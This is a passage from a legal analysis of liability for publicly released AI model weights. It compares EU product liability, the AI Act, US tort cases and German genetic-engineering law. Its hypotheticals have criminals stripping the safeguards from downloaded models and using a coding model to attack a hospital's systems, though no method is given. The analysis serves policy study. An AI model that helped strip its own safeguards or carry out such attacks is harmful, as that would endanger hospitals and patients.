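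A might fail because of its own licence. The Directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. The German memorandum notes that merely making it technically possible to add a component, or failing to forbid it, is not consent, but an open licence grants express permission. However, A never learned of C's particular change, and it would be strange to hold A liable for every version that strangers make. A court could avoid that result by reading consent as approval of a specific modification.

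| What happens | Who is strictly liable under the Directive, if the model was defective |
|---|---|
| A patient uses B's model at home and follows its bad advice | Nobody |
| A company builds B's model into a medical app | The company |
| A company builds A's model into a medical app | The company and A |
| C makes A's model dangerous and republishes it for free | Nobody, unless A's licence counts as consent |

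### The AI Act's second threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates developers rather than compensating victims. Article 53 requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on the model. Article 53(2) lifts these two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and describes the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

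Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers lose this relief if they monetise the model. This includes charging for it, making users buy support, or collecting personal data for purposes other than the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Developers can still sell optional services alongside a fully usable free model. The guidelines also exclude models whose licences restrict use to research or set special terms for very large users, as Meta's Llama licence does.

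A could therefore qualify for the relief if its cloud services are optional, even though its release is probably commercial under product liability law. Although the two laws share much of their vocabulary, the AI Act's relief depends on how the developer makes money from the model, while the Product Liability Directive's exception depends on whether the supply is part of a commercial activity.

The relief does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across society, even if they are given away under an open licence. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Whether a release is commercial therefore helps determine a developer's duties only below the threshold, because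 above it they depend on the model's danger.

Product liability has no such second threshold. If the file in the three cases took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, B would probably have to assess the file's risks as A would, unless one of the Act's research exemptions applied. But the Product Liability Directive would still not cover B, and the patient would have to prove that B was careless.

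One reason to treat regulation and compensation differently is that B can estimate the cost of a duty to test before it publishes, whereas damages might bankrupt it years later. But this is an argument for capping or insuring B's liability, and it doesn't justify making the patient's rights depend on whether the releaser had a business, once the law has recognized that the file is dangerous whoever publishes it.

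Thresholds based on danger have problems too. The number of calculations is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained specifically to attack networks may do more harm than a large one that writes essays. Such rules can also effectively ban the release of weights. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required developers to monitor their models after release, which nobody can do once strangers have the weights.

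### American product liability

In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) similarly limits product liability. Section 1 covers anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products" who supplies a defective one. Section 20(b) adds businesses that supply products without selling them, to promote the product or "some other commercial activity". For example, a cosmetics company that hands out free samples is covered because it hopes people will later buy the product.

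American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated a ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal court in Florida that did the same for a chatbot. In 2023, a California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims continue.

Even if AI models are products, whether product liability applies may depend on the releaser's motive. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer who publishes a model's weights without properly testing whether it might encourage self-harm. A teenager downloads the model, and it talks him into hurting himself. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies if the developer published the weights to gain a commercial advantage. If the developer had no such motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply, and the teenager would have to sue for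 negligence.

By commercial advantage, Ramakrishnan means what business strategists call commoditizing the complement. A company gives away one thing to increase demand for something else it sells, much as a ski resort might offer free buses from the city. A plans to do this, but B and C do not, so Ramakrishnan's distinction makes A's release commercial and theirs not commercial.

Courts could drop the requirement of a commercial motive, but Ramakrishnan warns against it because product liability usually extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, including shops that did not make the product. In another of his examples, a developer with no commercial motive publishes a model that gives the locations of nearby tall buildings even to users who have shown clear signs of being suicidal. A hobbyist builds the model into an application and puts it online for anyone to use. If the developer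 is liable without a commercial motive, the hobbyist should logically be liable too, which Ramakrishnan finds much less plausible.

A court could make an exception for hobbyists, but Ramakrishnan thinks that many such exceptions would make the law unpredictable. This is a good argument against stretching product liability but a weaker one for making commerce the test, because Ramakrishnan sees a difference between the developer and the hobbyist even though both lack a commercial motive.

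Courts' reasons for product liability help to explain the difference. Ramakrishnan quotes a Californian decision on Amazon that lists three: the defendant may be able to make the product safer, may be the only party the victim can reach, and may be able to spread the cost. The hobbyist can't do much about the model's safety and has no customers among whom to spread the cost. B can't spread the cost easily either, but it could have tested the model before publishing it, so on safety it is closer to A than to the hobbyist.

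Congress could replace these rules. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. How such a statute treats free releases would depend largely on whom it counts as a developer. If the term covers everyone who builds or substantially alters a system, it could include B, C and some hobbyists. If it covers only people in business, a free release without a commercial motive would fall outside the statute, as it probably falls outside the current rules.

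### Motives, foundations and identical files

People and companies often release weights for several reasons at once. In February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking a promise to put the public before profit. He offered to drop the case if the company renamed itself "ClosedAI". Nobel and colleagues recount that Musk's own company, xAI, then published the weights of its Grok model under an open licence. The release could have been a matter of principle, a way to attract developers, a move in a public quarrel with a competitor, or all three.

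A court might look at what a company did instead of what its managers wanted. If A's website offers the free file next to a button for renting a machine to run it, the court doesn't need A's internal emails to see the commercial purpose. But a competitor with the same strategy could publish its file on a hosting site in March and open its cloud service in September. A test based on visible conduct would treat that release as non-commercial for six months, while a test based on motive would require evidence that the company has a strong incentive not to create.

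C's position could also change over time. Suppose C publishes the model as a student and a year later founds a company around it, which offers the same file on its site. Only the second upload is commercial. A patient injured by the file may then have a claim under the Directive only if the harm came from a copy on the company's site rather than from C's original upload. The two copies are identical, and the person who ran the model may not remember where they got it.

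A company can also give the weights to a foundation to publish. The exception covers software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. Read literally, "or" means that non-commercial supply is enough, even if a company spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing the model and expects to earn it back. The German memorandum helps such a company by treating supply by non-profit bodies as generally non-commercial. But because it says only "generally", courts could still treat a foundation as part of its founder's business if it only carries out the founder's business plan.

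EU cybersecurity law has a middle category for such bodies. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties on makers of digital products and weaker duties on what it calls stewards of open-source software. According to the Prototype Fund, a German programme that supports open-source projects, stewards are bodies that look after software intended for commercial use. A foundation that publishes a company's model for other businesses to build on might fit that description. The Product Liability Directive has no equivalent category, so a foundation is either fully liable or outside the rules.

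The strongest objection to the commercial test is that it gives the patient better rights against A than against B or C, although all three published the same file. If liability follows the creation of risk, this difference is arbitrary. The profit theory explains it better, because it makes gain a necessary condition of liability. But a company that gives weights away and never earns anything from them can still be acting commercially, so the law does not require actual profit. It also does not limit damages to what the company earned.

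### The case for the commercial test

The commercial test protects people like Lasse Collin, the unpaid maintainer of XZ Utils, from liability for mistakes that reasonable care would not have prevented. Strict liability would be more likely than Choi's proposed duty of care to drive such volunteers away, because they could not avoid it by being careful.

Victims can still recover damages when the law protects volunteers, because it makes businesses further along the chain liable. Choi objects that maintainers often understand a component better than the companies that use it. But negligence law still gives maintainers a reason to take care, and a company that has to pay for a component's defects has a reason to test it or pay someone to maintain it.

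The test is also familiar. The German memorandum notes that the Directive's definition of supply matches one in a 2008 EU decision on marketing products, so lawyers and regulators have had years to work out what a commercial activity is. The same phrase alarmed open-source developers when it appeared in the proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that the final text and the Commission's guidance of July 2026 clarified it in a way that spares individual contributors and projects that make no money. The guidance is not binding and concerns a different law, but it suggests that officials can make the phrase workable. A test of how dangerous a model is would need expert evidence about the model's abilities in almost every case.

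These are good reasons to keep the commercial test for ordinary defects. When a volunteer's model gives a patient the wrong dose, it will often have come through the clinic's software supplier, which has customers and insurance. The reasons are much weaker when a criminal downloads the file and uses it directly, because no business has built the model into a product. If the releaser was B or C, the patient injured in the attack has nobody to hold strictly liable.

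## Research releases

So far B, the charitable institute, has defended itself by pointing out that it earned nothing. It could also argue that it released the model so that scientists could study it. That second defence could protect A, the company, if it published a model so that outsiders could check its safety claims, while the first could protect a campaign group that does no science and publishes a model to make a political point. Anyone who wants the law to favour research therefore has to look at how much science a release makes possible and how much danger it adds.

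### A paper, twenty researchers or everyone

B could publish a paper on how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests, without releasing the weights. Other scientists could use and criticize the method, but few could afford to retrain the model, so they would have to take most of the results on trust. The paper would give a criminal little help in breaking into a hospital's network unless it described an attack in detail.

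B could also give the weights to researchers whose identity and plans it had checked. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) lists what researchers gain from open generative models: stable experimental conditions, results that other teams can reproduce, cheap adaptation, and the ability to study a model's internal workings. Most of these benefits come from having the weights, so a researcher keeps them even if the public cannot download the model.

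Publishing the weights would give access to people B would never have found or might have turned away, such as students at small universities and auditors who work alone. Some of them would notice things that established laboratories miss. But it would also be far more dangerous. Suppose one in 50,000 people who obtain the file would use it for a serious attack. If 100,000 people download it, the chance of at least one attack is about 86 per cent. If only twenty vetted researchers receive it, the chance is 0.04 per cent, even if they are no more honest than anyone else.

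The bigger risk with vetted access is a leak. If each of the twenty recipients has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent, and a leak would have much the same effect as publication by B. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week.

Vetted access would already have produced much of the value of B's research, so only the additional science that an open release makes possible counts in its favour.

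### Germany's Genetic Engineering Act

German law has long held laboratories liable for dangers they create without seeking a profit. Under section 32 of the Genetic Engineering Act, as published by the federal justice ministry, an operator must pay if an organism's engineered properties kill or injure someone or damage property. The operator is whoever runs the laboratory or carries out the field trial. Liability is strict, and the section makes no exception for research. The usual reason is that scientists cannot fully predict how engineered organisms will behave, so nobody can say how much care would be enough.

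The Act favours research in other ways. An authority must hold a public hearing before it approves a laboratory for the most dangerous classes of work, but only if the work is commercial. Research institutions with charitable status pay no fees. The legislators were evidently willing to treat science more leniently, but they still made scientists compensate the people they harm.

Section 33 caps an operator's liability at €85 million. If the claims from one incident come to €170 million, each victim receives half of their claim. The cap is the same for a university and a pharmaceutical company, so it does not depend on what either earned.

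The Act's one concession to publicly funded laboratories concerns insurance. The Act provides for a regulation that would require operators of higher-risk laboratories to arrange insurance or a similar guarantee. Section 36 exempts the federal government, the states and other public-law bodies, which include most German universities, but they remain liable under section 32. The exemption does not depend on doing research, so it probably exists because the state can pay. B, as a private charity, would have to arrange cover even if a public university did the same experiments without any.

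*Gentechnikgesetz (GenTG)* (Pareras, 2025), a letter from the German insurers' association to the justice ministry, put the number of higher-risk facilities approved in 2024 at about 2,000. Pareras thought most of them, such as those at universities, were probably exempt from the duty to arrange insurance. Few insurers cover genetic engineering, and many general business policies exclude it. Even so, the association knew of no shortage of cover and no problems with uninsured damage. It opposed the regulation because it feared that some laboratories would lose their insurance and have to close.

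The letter suggests that laboratory research can continue under strict liability, at least when liability is capped and the state backs most of the laboratories. It is weaker evidence about model weights, because laboratories try to contain their organisms, while B would be releasing its model. Insurers may have seen few claims because the laboratories' containment mostly works.

### Freedom of research and irreversible releases

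The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged parts of the Act before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. According to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, the state argued that the Act's broad definition of marketing and its liability rules together made every field trial an incalculable financial risk, which would halt research that depended on such trials.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected the challenge to the Genetic Engineering Act. It did not rule on section 32, but it upheld section 36a, which helps farmers claim compensation when engineered pollen makes their crops harder to sell. Because section 36a can apply to universities, the court considered whether it violated academic freedom. According to the court's press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the burden was reasonable even for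 people acting for research purposes, partly because engineered material is difficult or impossible to stop from spreading once released, a problem that published model weights share.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court drew on both gain and the creation of risk when it gave three reasons for making a landowner pay for pollen that drifts next door: the landowner is responsible for the interference, can best remove it, and benefits from the use of the land. If a research lab publishes its model weights for everyone, only the first reason clearly applies. The lab cannot remove the copies, and it benefits only if scientific reputation counts as a benefit.

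Another part of the Act puts extra duties on people who handle approved engineered organisms for profit. The court accepted this difference in treatment primarily because these people use the organisms on a larger scale and so endanger others more, and partly because they gain more. Profit here is mainly a rough measure of danger. It would be a poor measure for model weights, since a free file may reach many more people than one that costs money.

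The court also explained why the law can treat field trials differently from products on general sale. An authority can adapt the conditions of a trial to one experiment and one field, whereas a marketing permit covers many farms. Similarly, B can require a vetted laboratory to keep the model on a machine with no internet connection and delete it afterwards, but it cannot realistically enforce such terms against 100,000 strangers.

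Section 32 stops applying once an authority has approved an engineered product and the product reaches the market. Ordinary product liability then applies, but the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered a defect caused by the genetic engineering. If a legislature copied this rule for AI, B would remain strictly liable until an authority had examined the model and approved it for general release.

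It would also have to decide how far an operator is liable when a criminal causes the damage. The German Act does not reduce an operator's liability when a third party's act also caused the damage. The Austrian statute, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 79c GTG Ausschluß der Haftung*, is more lenient. An operator owes nothing if an outsider who meant to cause harm did the damage despite all the required safety measures. That exception suits a laboratory after a burglar breaks into its locked freezer, but it suits B much less well because B gave the file to everyone who asked.

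### Exemptions for AI research

Atkinson proposes a safe harbour for research on generative AI. He worked as a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer of open models, and he is sceptical of developers who expect special treatment because their models are open. To qualify, a releaser would have to meet four conditions:

- it is a non-profit organization;
- its main purpose is scientific research, not product development;
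- it releases everything for non-commercial use only, under licences that require people to share any adapted version on the same terms;
- it gives access only to verified, legitimate researchers.

Anyone else could ask a democratic body for an exemption and would have to justify the need for it.

Atkinson is mainly concerned with breaches of copyright, privacy and contract, so he does not propose freeing laboratories from paying people they injure. His conditions are still useful for thinking about injuries. The first and third concern money, and B could meet both while publishing a model that shuts down hospitals. The fourth protects the hospital most, and B fails it by letting everyone download the file. C, the doctoral student, is not an organization and so fails the first condition, however carefully C chooses the recipients. For injuries, it would make more sense to keep the fourth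 condition and drop the first.

Some researchers reply that science needs permissive licences. Atkinson doubts that many would refuse a good model because its licence ruled out military or commercial use. He points to a licence the Allen Institute created, which required users to file risk reports and let the institute publicly name anyone who misused its work. Such a licence would tell B more about honest users, but a criminal would not file a report.

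The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, took a stricter position in 2023, when the EU was considering an AI liability directive, which it later abandoned. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) gave the institute's view that the directive should cover open-source systems whether or not they were commercial. She argued that strangers can strip the safeguards from a university's model as easily as from a company's. The institute wanted strict liability for general-purpose systems that took more than 10²³ calculations to train, partly for a reason close to Fletcher's, that victims do not impose such risks in return.

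The institute did not oppose an exemption for "exclusively academic purposes". The exemption would cover certain uses, not everything an academic publishes. A professor who studies B's model in a closed laboratory uses it only for academic purposes. An open release is much harder to describe that way, because B does not know what most of the people who download the file will do with it.

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions, both in article 2. One excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A loses the second exemption on the day it publishes, since the Act covers models that a business supplies free of charge.

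B's position is less certain. If it shares the weights only with vetted scientists who agree to use them only for research, the first exemption probably applies. If it lets anyone download them for any purpose, it cannot easily claim that research is the sole purpose, though it could argue that its reason for building the model is what counts. B might also argue that it never placed the model on the market, because the Act's definition, like the product liability exception for non-commercial software, refers to commercial activity. Either argument, if it succeeded, would free B from the Act's regulatory duties but not from the hospital's claim.

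### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

In the United States, B could object that making it pay for publishing a file punishes speech. The best-known precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program. The government treated the program as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that Bernstein's source code, the text that programmers write, was speech under the First Amendment, and that the government could not require a licence before he published it, at least under rules that gave officials so much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

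The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers read and write source code to explain ideas to one another, and it said it was not holding that all software is expressive. The case also concerned permission to publish, whereas the hospital wants damages for harm that has already happened. That difference helps the hospital only a little, because the First Amendment also limits damages, for example in libel cases.

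The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. People load weights into a computer to make it do something. They don't write them, or read them to find out what somebody thinks. Some researchers do examine weights directly to learn how a model works, but biologists learn from examining bacteria too, and being a source of knowledge doesn't make either one speech.

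Even if weights are sometimes speech, the law may still regulate what they do. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2000 decision, upheld on appeal, that barred a developer from publishing a program for breaking DVD encryption. The appeals court accepted that the program was partly speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

The most important recent ruling concerns files for printing guns at home. New Jersey made it illegal to give such files to anyone except licensed gun manufacturers, and a company that publishes them sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects some code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses, or means to use, for expression. The company had not alleged enough facts to show that its files were protected. According to *Is Code Protected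 Speech?* (2026), the unanimous court created a five-factor test for deciding when code is protected.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, but only if judges find the code expressive enough. Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reported that the court refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more".

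Under the appeals court's approach, B would have to show that scientists exchange ideas through the file. That would be easier for a release to twenty researchers who publish their findings than for a release to 100,000 strangers who mostly want a working chatbot. B's paper has much stronger protection than either release because it is written to be read. The speech objection is therefore strongest for the paper, which is also the least dangerous way to share the research.

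### B's liability for restricted and open access

Suppose first that B shares the weights with twenty vetted researchers, and one of them secretly uses the model to attack the hospital. As before, if B was not at fault, it owes nothing under the narrow version of the profit theory, but may owe the whole loss under the wide version if its scientific reputation counts as a gain.

Under the risk-creation theory, B's contribution was small, because it exposed the hospital to twenty people it had checked, and the researcher who broke the agreement created most of the danger. An American court would probably not find the activity abnormally dangerous, because careful vetting and security can remove much of the risk. Negligence suits this case better, and B should pay if it skipped the checks or ignored a warning about the researcher. A statute modelled on the German Act would be stricter, because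 it would make B liable for the technology it works with, however low the risk in this case.

Suppose B publishes the same file for everyone. B still earns nothing and gains at most a slightly better reputation. The danger to the hospital is much greater, but that increase doesn't affect B's liability under either version of the profit theory.

The risk-creation theory makes B liable if the model adds substantially to what criminals could already do, because B has then knowingly created a danger that it cannot withdraw. B's scientific purpose does not reduce the hospital's loss. Purpose can still matter under a test that weighs an activity's value to the community, such as the six-factor American test. But a court applying such a test should ask what the other 99,980 people contributed to science that the twenty vetted researchers could not.

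## When someone else misuses the weights

Other people may modify a model before the criminal uses it. Suppose B, the charitable institute, publishes a model that writes good code. A small security company fine-tunes it to find flaws in hospital software, so that hospitals can fix them, and puts its version on a hosting site. The criminal downloads that version, strips out the remaining safeguards and shuts down the hospital's records for a week. B can argue that two decisions by others came between its release and the damage, and that one of those decisions was a crime.

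### From the releaser to the hospital

| Who | What they gain | Danger they add | Last chance to prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | No money | Puts a capable coding model in strangers' hands | Before publishing |
| Security company | Customers | Skill at finding flaws in hospital software | Before uploading its version |
| Hosting site | Advertising revenue | Makes the file easy to find | Until the criminal downloads the file |
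| Criminal | Perhaps a ransom | The attack itself | At any time |
| Hospital | Nothing | None to the others | Before the attack, by fixing flaws and keeping backups |

The people who gain are not always the people who add danger. Both the profit theory and the risk-creation theory point to the company, but only the profit theory points to the hosting site, which earns money and adds little danger. Only the risk-creation theory points to B, because B earns nothing but adds a good deal of danger.

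The security company made the model more dangerous without meaning to, because an attacker can exploit the same flaws that a defender wants to fix. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how each party in such cases lacks information. B can't predict every change that strangers will make to its model, and the company may know too little about that model to recognize the danger it has created.

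Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting what others can change. A company that keeps its weights private can enforce such restrictions. B can write them into its licence but has no practical means of enforcing them.

In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer gives a copy of its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may be liable, but that the developer should not be unless it had some reason to suspect the university would be careless.

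B had no reason to suspect the security company either. But the developer in Ramakrishnan's example chose one recipient and could assess it, whereas B gave the file to everyone. B's lack of suspicion about any particular person matters very little, because it could be confident that some people who downloaded the model would be careless and a few would be criminals.

### When a crime breaks the chain

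The hospital has to show that its loss would not have happened without B's release, and that the release and the loss are connected closely enough for the law to hold B responsible. A later crime can make that connection too weak, even when the loss certainly would not have happened without the release. American lawyers call such a crime a superseding cause.

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the modern trend is that misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have warned the public about misuse for years, so they would find it hard to call it unforeseeable. However, courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, so the outcome is less certain than the test suggests.

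Ramakrishnan cites an American rule, section 449 of the Restatement (Second), under which a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys on a café table with the address attached can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving the keys there careless.

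A lawsuit over the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States tested how far this reasoning goes. Someone posted letters containing anthrax to several people, and one letter reached a publishing company in Florida, where Robert Stevens inhaled the bacteria and died. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, claiming that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories. She alleged that samples had been disappearing from an army laboratory since 1992 and that security was still poor. The government replied that it owed no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal.

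The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, asked the Supreme Court of Florida whether such a duty existed. In *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008), Justice Anstead answered for the majority that it did. A laboratory that handles extremely dangerous materials owes the general public a duty to take reasonable care to stop outsiders from obtaining and spreading them.

The government had argued that the widow was complaining about a failure to act, and the law rarely requires people to rescue strangers. Anstead disagreed because the laboratories had created a new danger by choosing to work with anthrax, and poor security was a careless way of doing that work. He compared the poor security to a train driver's failure to blow the whistle, which courts treat as bad driving rather than a mere failure to act. He also repeated an earlier Florida statement that "as the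 risk grows greater, so does the duty".

Profit and commercial purpose played no part in this reasoning. However, the decision concerned negligence. The widow had conceded that she could not bring a strict liability claim against the government, which had not waived its immunity from such claims. Justice Wells, dissenting, thought that strict liability was the right framework for such dangerous materials. But he would have answered no, because in his view strict liability did not extend to the general public.

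Alaska's highest court had gone further thirty years earlier. In December 1973 four young men broke into an explosives storehouse outside Anchorage and set a charge, apparently to hide an earlier theft. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up, damaging buildings more than two miles away. The companies that ran the storehouse had put it on land the government had set aside for explosives. They argued that the intruders had caused the explosion.

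In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), Justice Matthews held companies that stored explosives strictly liable after thieves caused an explosion at the site to cover up a theft. He asked whether it was highly extraordinary, looking back, that storing explosives had led to this harm, and concluded that it was not. The companies knew that thieves had broken into their stores at least six times before, and setting fire to a building to cover up a theft is not so rare. The court did not require the companies to have foreseen the details, because an explosion at the site was the kind of harm that made storage dangerous.

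Matthews gave a reason for this that combines the two theories of liability. Matthews wrote that strict liability applies to people who store explosives because they have created an unusual risk. In the next sentence, Matthews added that the companies had "created the risk for the benefit of their own enterprise", while the neighbours had no connection with it except the damage. A supporter of the profit theory can point to the word "benefit", and the benefit helps explain why the companies should pay instead of the neighbours. But nothing in the judgment suggests that the result would have changed if a charity had kept the explosives to clear land for farmers.

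### Selling a gun and firing it

The strongest precedent for B involves a handgun small enough to hide in a belt buckle. In July 1982 a prisoner escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with one. Burkett sued the manufacturers. A federal court dismissed his negligence and product liability claims, so he argued instead that making and selling such guns was abnormally dangerous.

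The Supreme Court of Oregon rejected the argument in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985). Justice Jones accepted that firing a gun might be abnormally dangerous, but said that strict liability requires the danger to lie in the defendant's own activity. Nobody claimed that the factory was dangerous to its neighbours. He quoted a federal judge's statement that marketing a handgun "is not dangerous in and of itself". Because the court found that the activity was not abnormally dangerous, it did not decide whether the prisoner's crime broke the chain of causation.

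This distinction between distributing a dangerous thing and using it is well established in American law. Ramakrishnan explains that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell or distribute dangerous items. Courts sometimes reject negligence claims too. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check whether a customer has a driving licence, even though some customers will drive badly. States differ more over guns, and in 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. No similar statute protects people who release model weights.

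Releasing weights for free is more like selling a gun than storing explosives. B hands over the file deliberately, the harm happens somewhere else, and the weights do nothing until somebody runs them. The explosives near Anchorage endangered the neighbours even while in storage. If an American court follows *Burkett*, B will probably not be strictly liable.

But the comparison with guns has limits. A licensed dealer must run a background check before each sale, which arms one customer, while B's single upload can supply any number of people without checks. *Burkett* also has a weak point. Strict liability is supposed to deal with danger that remains after people have taken reasonable care. Negligence law does little to make criminals careful, so a court that assumes everyone will use a gun lawfully ignores most of the danger in selling one.

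For negligence, *Stevens* is a better guide. Ramakrishnan applies it to an AI company whose poor security lets an employee steal its weights and use the model to kill many people. If a laboratory must take care to keep anthrax from thieves, it should not be free to mail samples to anyone who asks. Similarly, it would be strange if A, the company, owed the hospital a duty to prevent the theft of its weights but no duty when it decided to publish them.

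B can fairly reply that posting anthrax to strangers helps almost nobody, whereas publishing a model helps thousands of honest people. The comparison therefore shows that B must consider what criminals will do, but it doesn't show that publishing is always careless. B might reasonably publish a coding model after testing it, but might be careless to do so if the model had broken into a simulated hospital during those tests.

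The duty also has to allow developers to release models that help with ordinary tasks. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals a stranger's cryptocurrency. He also imagines a model that makes sending e-mail much faster, which a criminal uses to spread malicious software. He thinks it implausible that the developers should pay just because their models made these crimes easier.

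One reply is to limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that attacks power stations by itself may qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software would, or one that finds them only in simple software. In his view, these abilities differ in how much harm they are likely to cause, and negligence already takes that into account. This is a fair objection to a list of forbidden skills, but it is less persuasive when a releaser's own tests have shown that its model can carry out the attack from beginning to end.

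### Liability based on control

Some people would make liability depend on control rather than profit or risk. In the essay *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, 2026), Dries Buytaert argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choices that made the harm possible. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free system for running websites. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent shop, he holds the shop's owner responsible. But the project controls when to announce a reported security flaw and publish a fix, so it is responsible for those decisions.

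In Buytaert's view, the same division works for AI. Model developers control training, testing and release, while the people who build products control what data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command does nothing unless somebody has given the software permission to run it. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

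This allocates responsibility sensibly for many accidents, because an honest business often stands between the releaser and the victim. If a clinic's software supplier lets a model change prescriptions without a doctor's approval, the supplier should be responsible for that choice. This approach works less well for the attack on the hospital. The criminal built the attacking system, chose its tools and approved its actions, so the only person in control after the download was the one who wanted the harm to happen.

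The European Parliament had linked liability to control six years earlier. In October 2020 it voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems. The draft rules in its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adapted the expert group's distinction between frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator was someone who both had some control over the system's risk and benefited from its operation. A backend operator was still someone who provided continuing support.

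The draft defined control broadly, as any action that influences how a system operates and so how far it exposes others to risk. C, the doctoral student, might have had control in that sense by uploading the file. But C gained nothing from the criminal's use of it and provided no continuing support, so C was neither kind of operator. A probably wouldn't have been an operator either if it only published the file, because its cloud revenue came from other customers. The benefit requirement would thus have left the criminal as the only operator.

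Another provision of the European Parliament's draft covered tampering with systems that were not high-risk. If a third party interfered with such a system and caused harm, the operator would have had to pay when the victim could not trace that person or recover money from them. This would have helped the victims of a criminal who hijacked an honest company's customer-service system, but not the hospital, because its attacker was running their own copy. The Commission never turned the draft into law.

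Releasers often cite their lack of control as a defence, but C had complete control until the upload, and giving it up was the choice that exposed the hospital to danger. On the day of the attack, C couldn't see what the criminal was doing and couldn't have stopped it. But a driver who jumps out of a moving car also has no control over it when it hits someone, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

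If this reply applied to every transfer, it would wrongly blame someone who sells a car for a crash the buyer has a year later, because the seller gives up control too. But the car goes to an identifiable owner who has a licence and insurance and whom the police can stop, whereas C left the model with nobody in particular. Giving up control is much riskier when the thing is dangerous and no responsible person takes over.

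French courts took the other approach in the case of Dr Franck, whose car killed a postman after it was stolen. He did not have to pay, because the thief had taken control of the car. The explosives companies in Anchorage also lost control to thieves, but they had to pay. Liability depends on who controlled the thing at the moment of the harm under the French rule, and on who created the danger under the Alaskan rule.

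Buytaert accepts that a release may matter more than anything that happens later. He writes that nobody might have meaningful control again once the weights of a model that made catastrophe much easier were public. If control includes the decision to release, the theory gives nearly the same answer as risk creation, because C is responsible for using that control to put other people in danger. The idea of control adds a way to choose among several people who created a risk together, by asking which of them could have prevented the harm and when.

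### Proving which model the criminal used

Even if the hospital persuades a court that releasers owe it a duty, it still has to prove that the criminal used this particular model. That is hard because the criminal ran the file on private machines and then vanished, and other models can write similar code. The hospital might be able to prove it if the police find the criminal's computer with the file still on it, but a victim often doesn't know that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who loses their bank login details and never learns that an AI system helped to steal them.

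A physical substance can raise the same difficulty. Almost three years after Robert Stevens's widow won her argument about the duty of care, the United States (2011) asked the trial court to dismiss her case, arguing in part that the government's conduct had not in fact caused his death. The parties settled later that year, and the government paid $2.5 million without admitting liability. Investigators in that case could examine the anthrax, whereas a computer attack may leave nothing that identifies the model used.

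If the criminal had used a closed model on A's own computers, A might have logs of who asked for what and when. Ramakrishnan points out the perverse result that a company can reduce its liability by choosing the riskier way to release a model.

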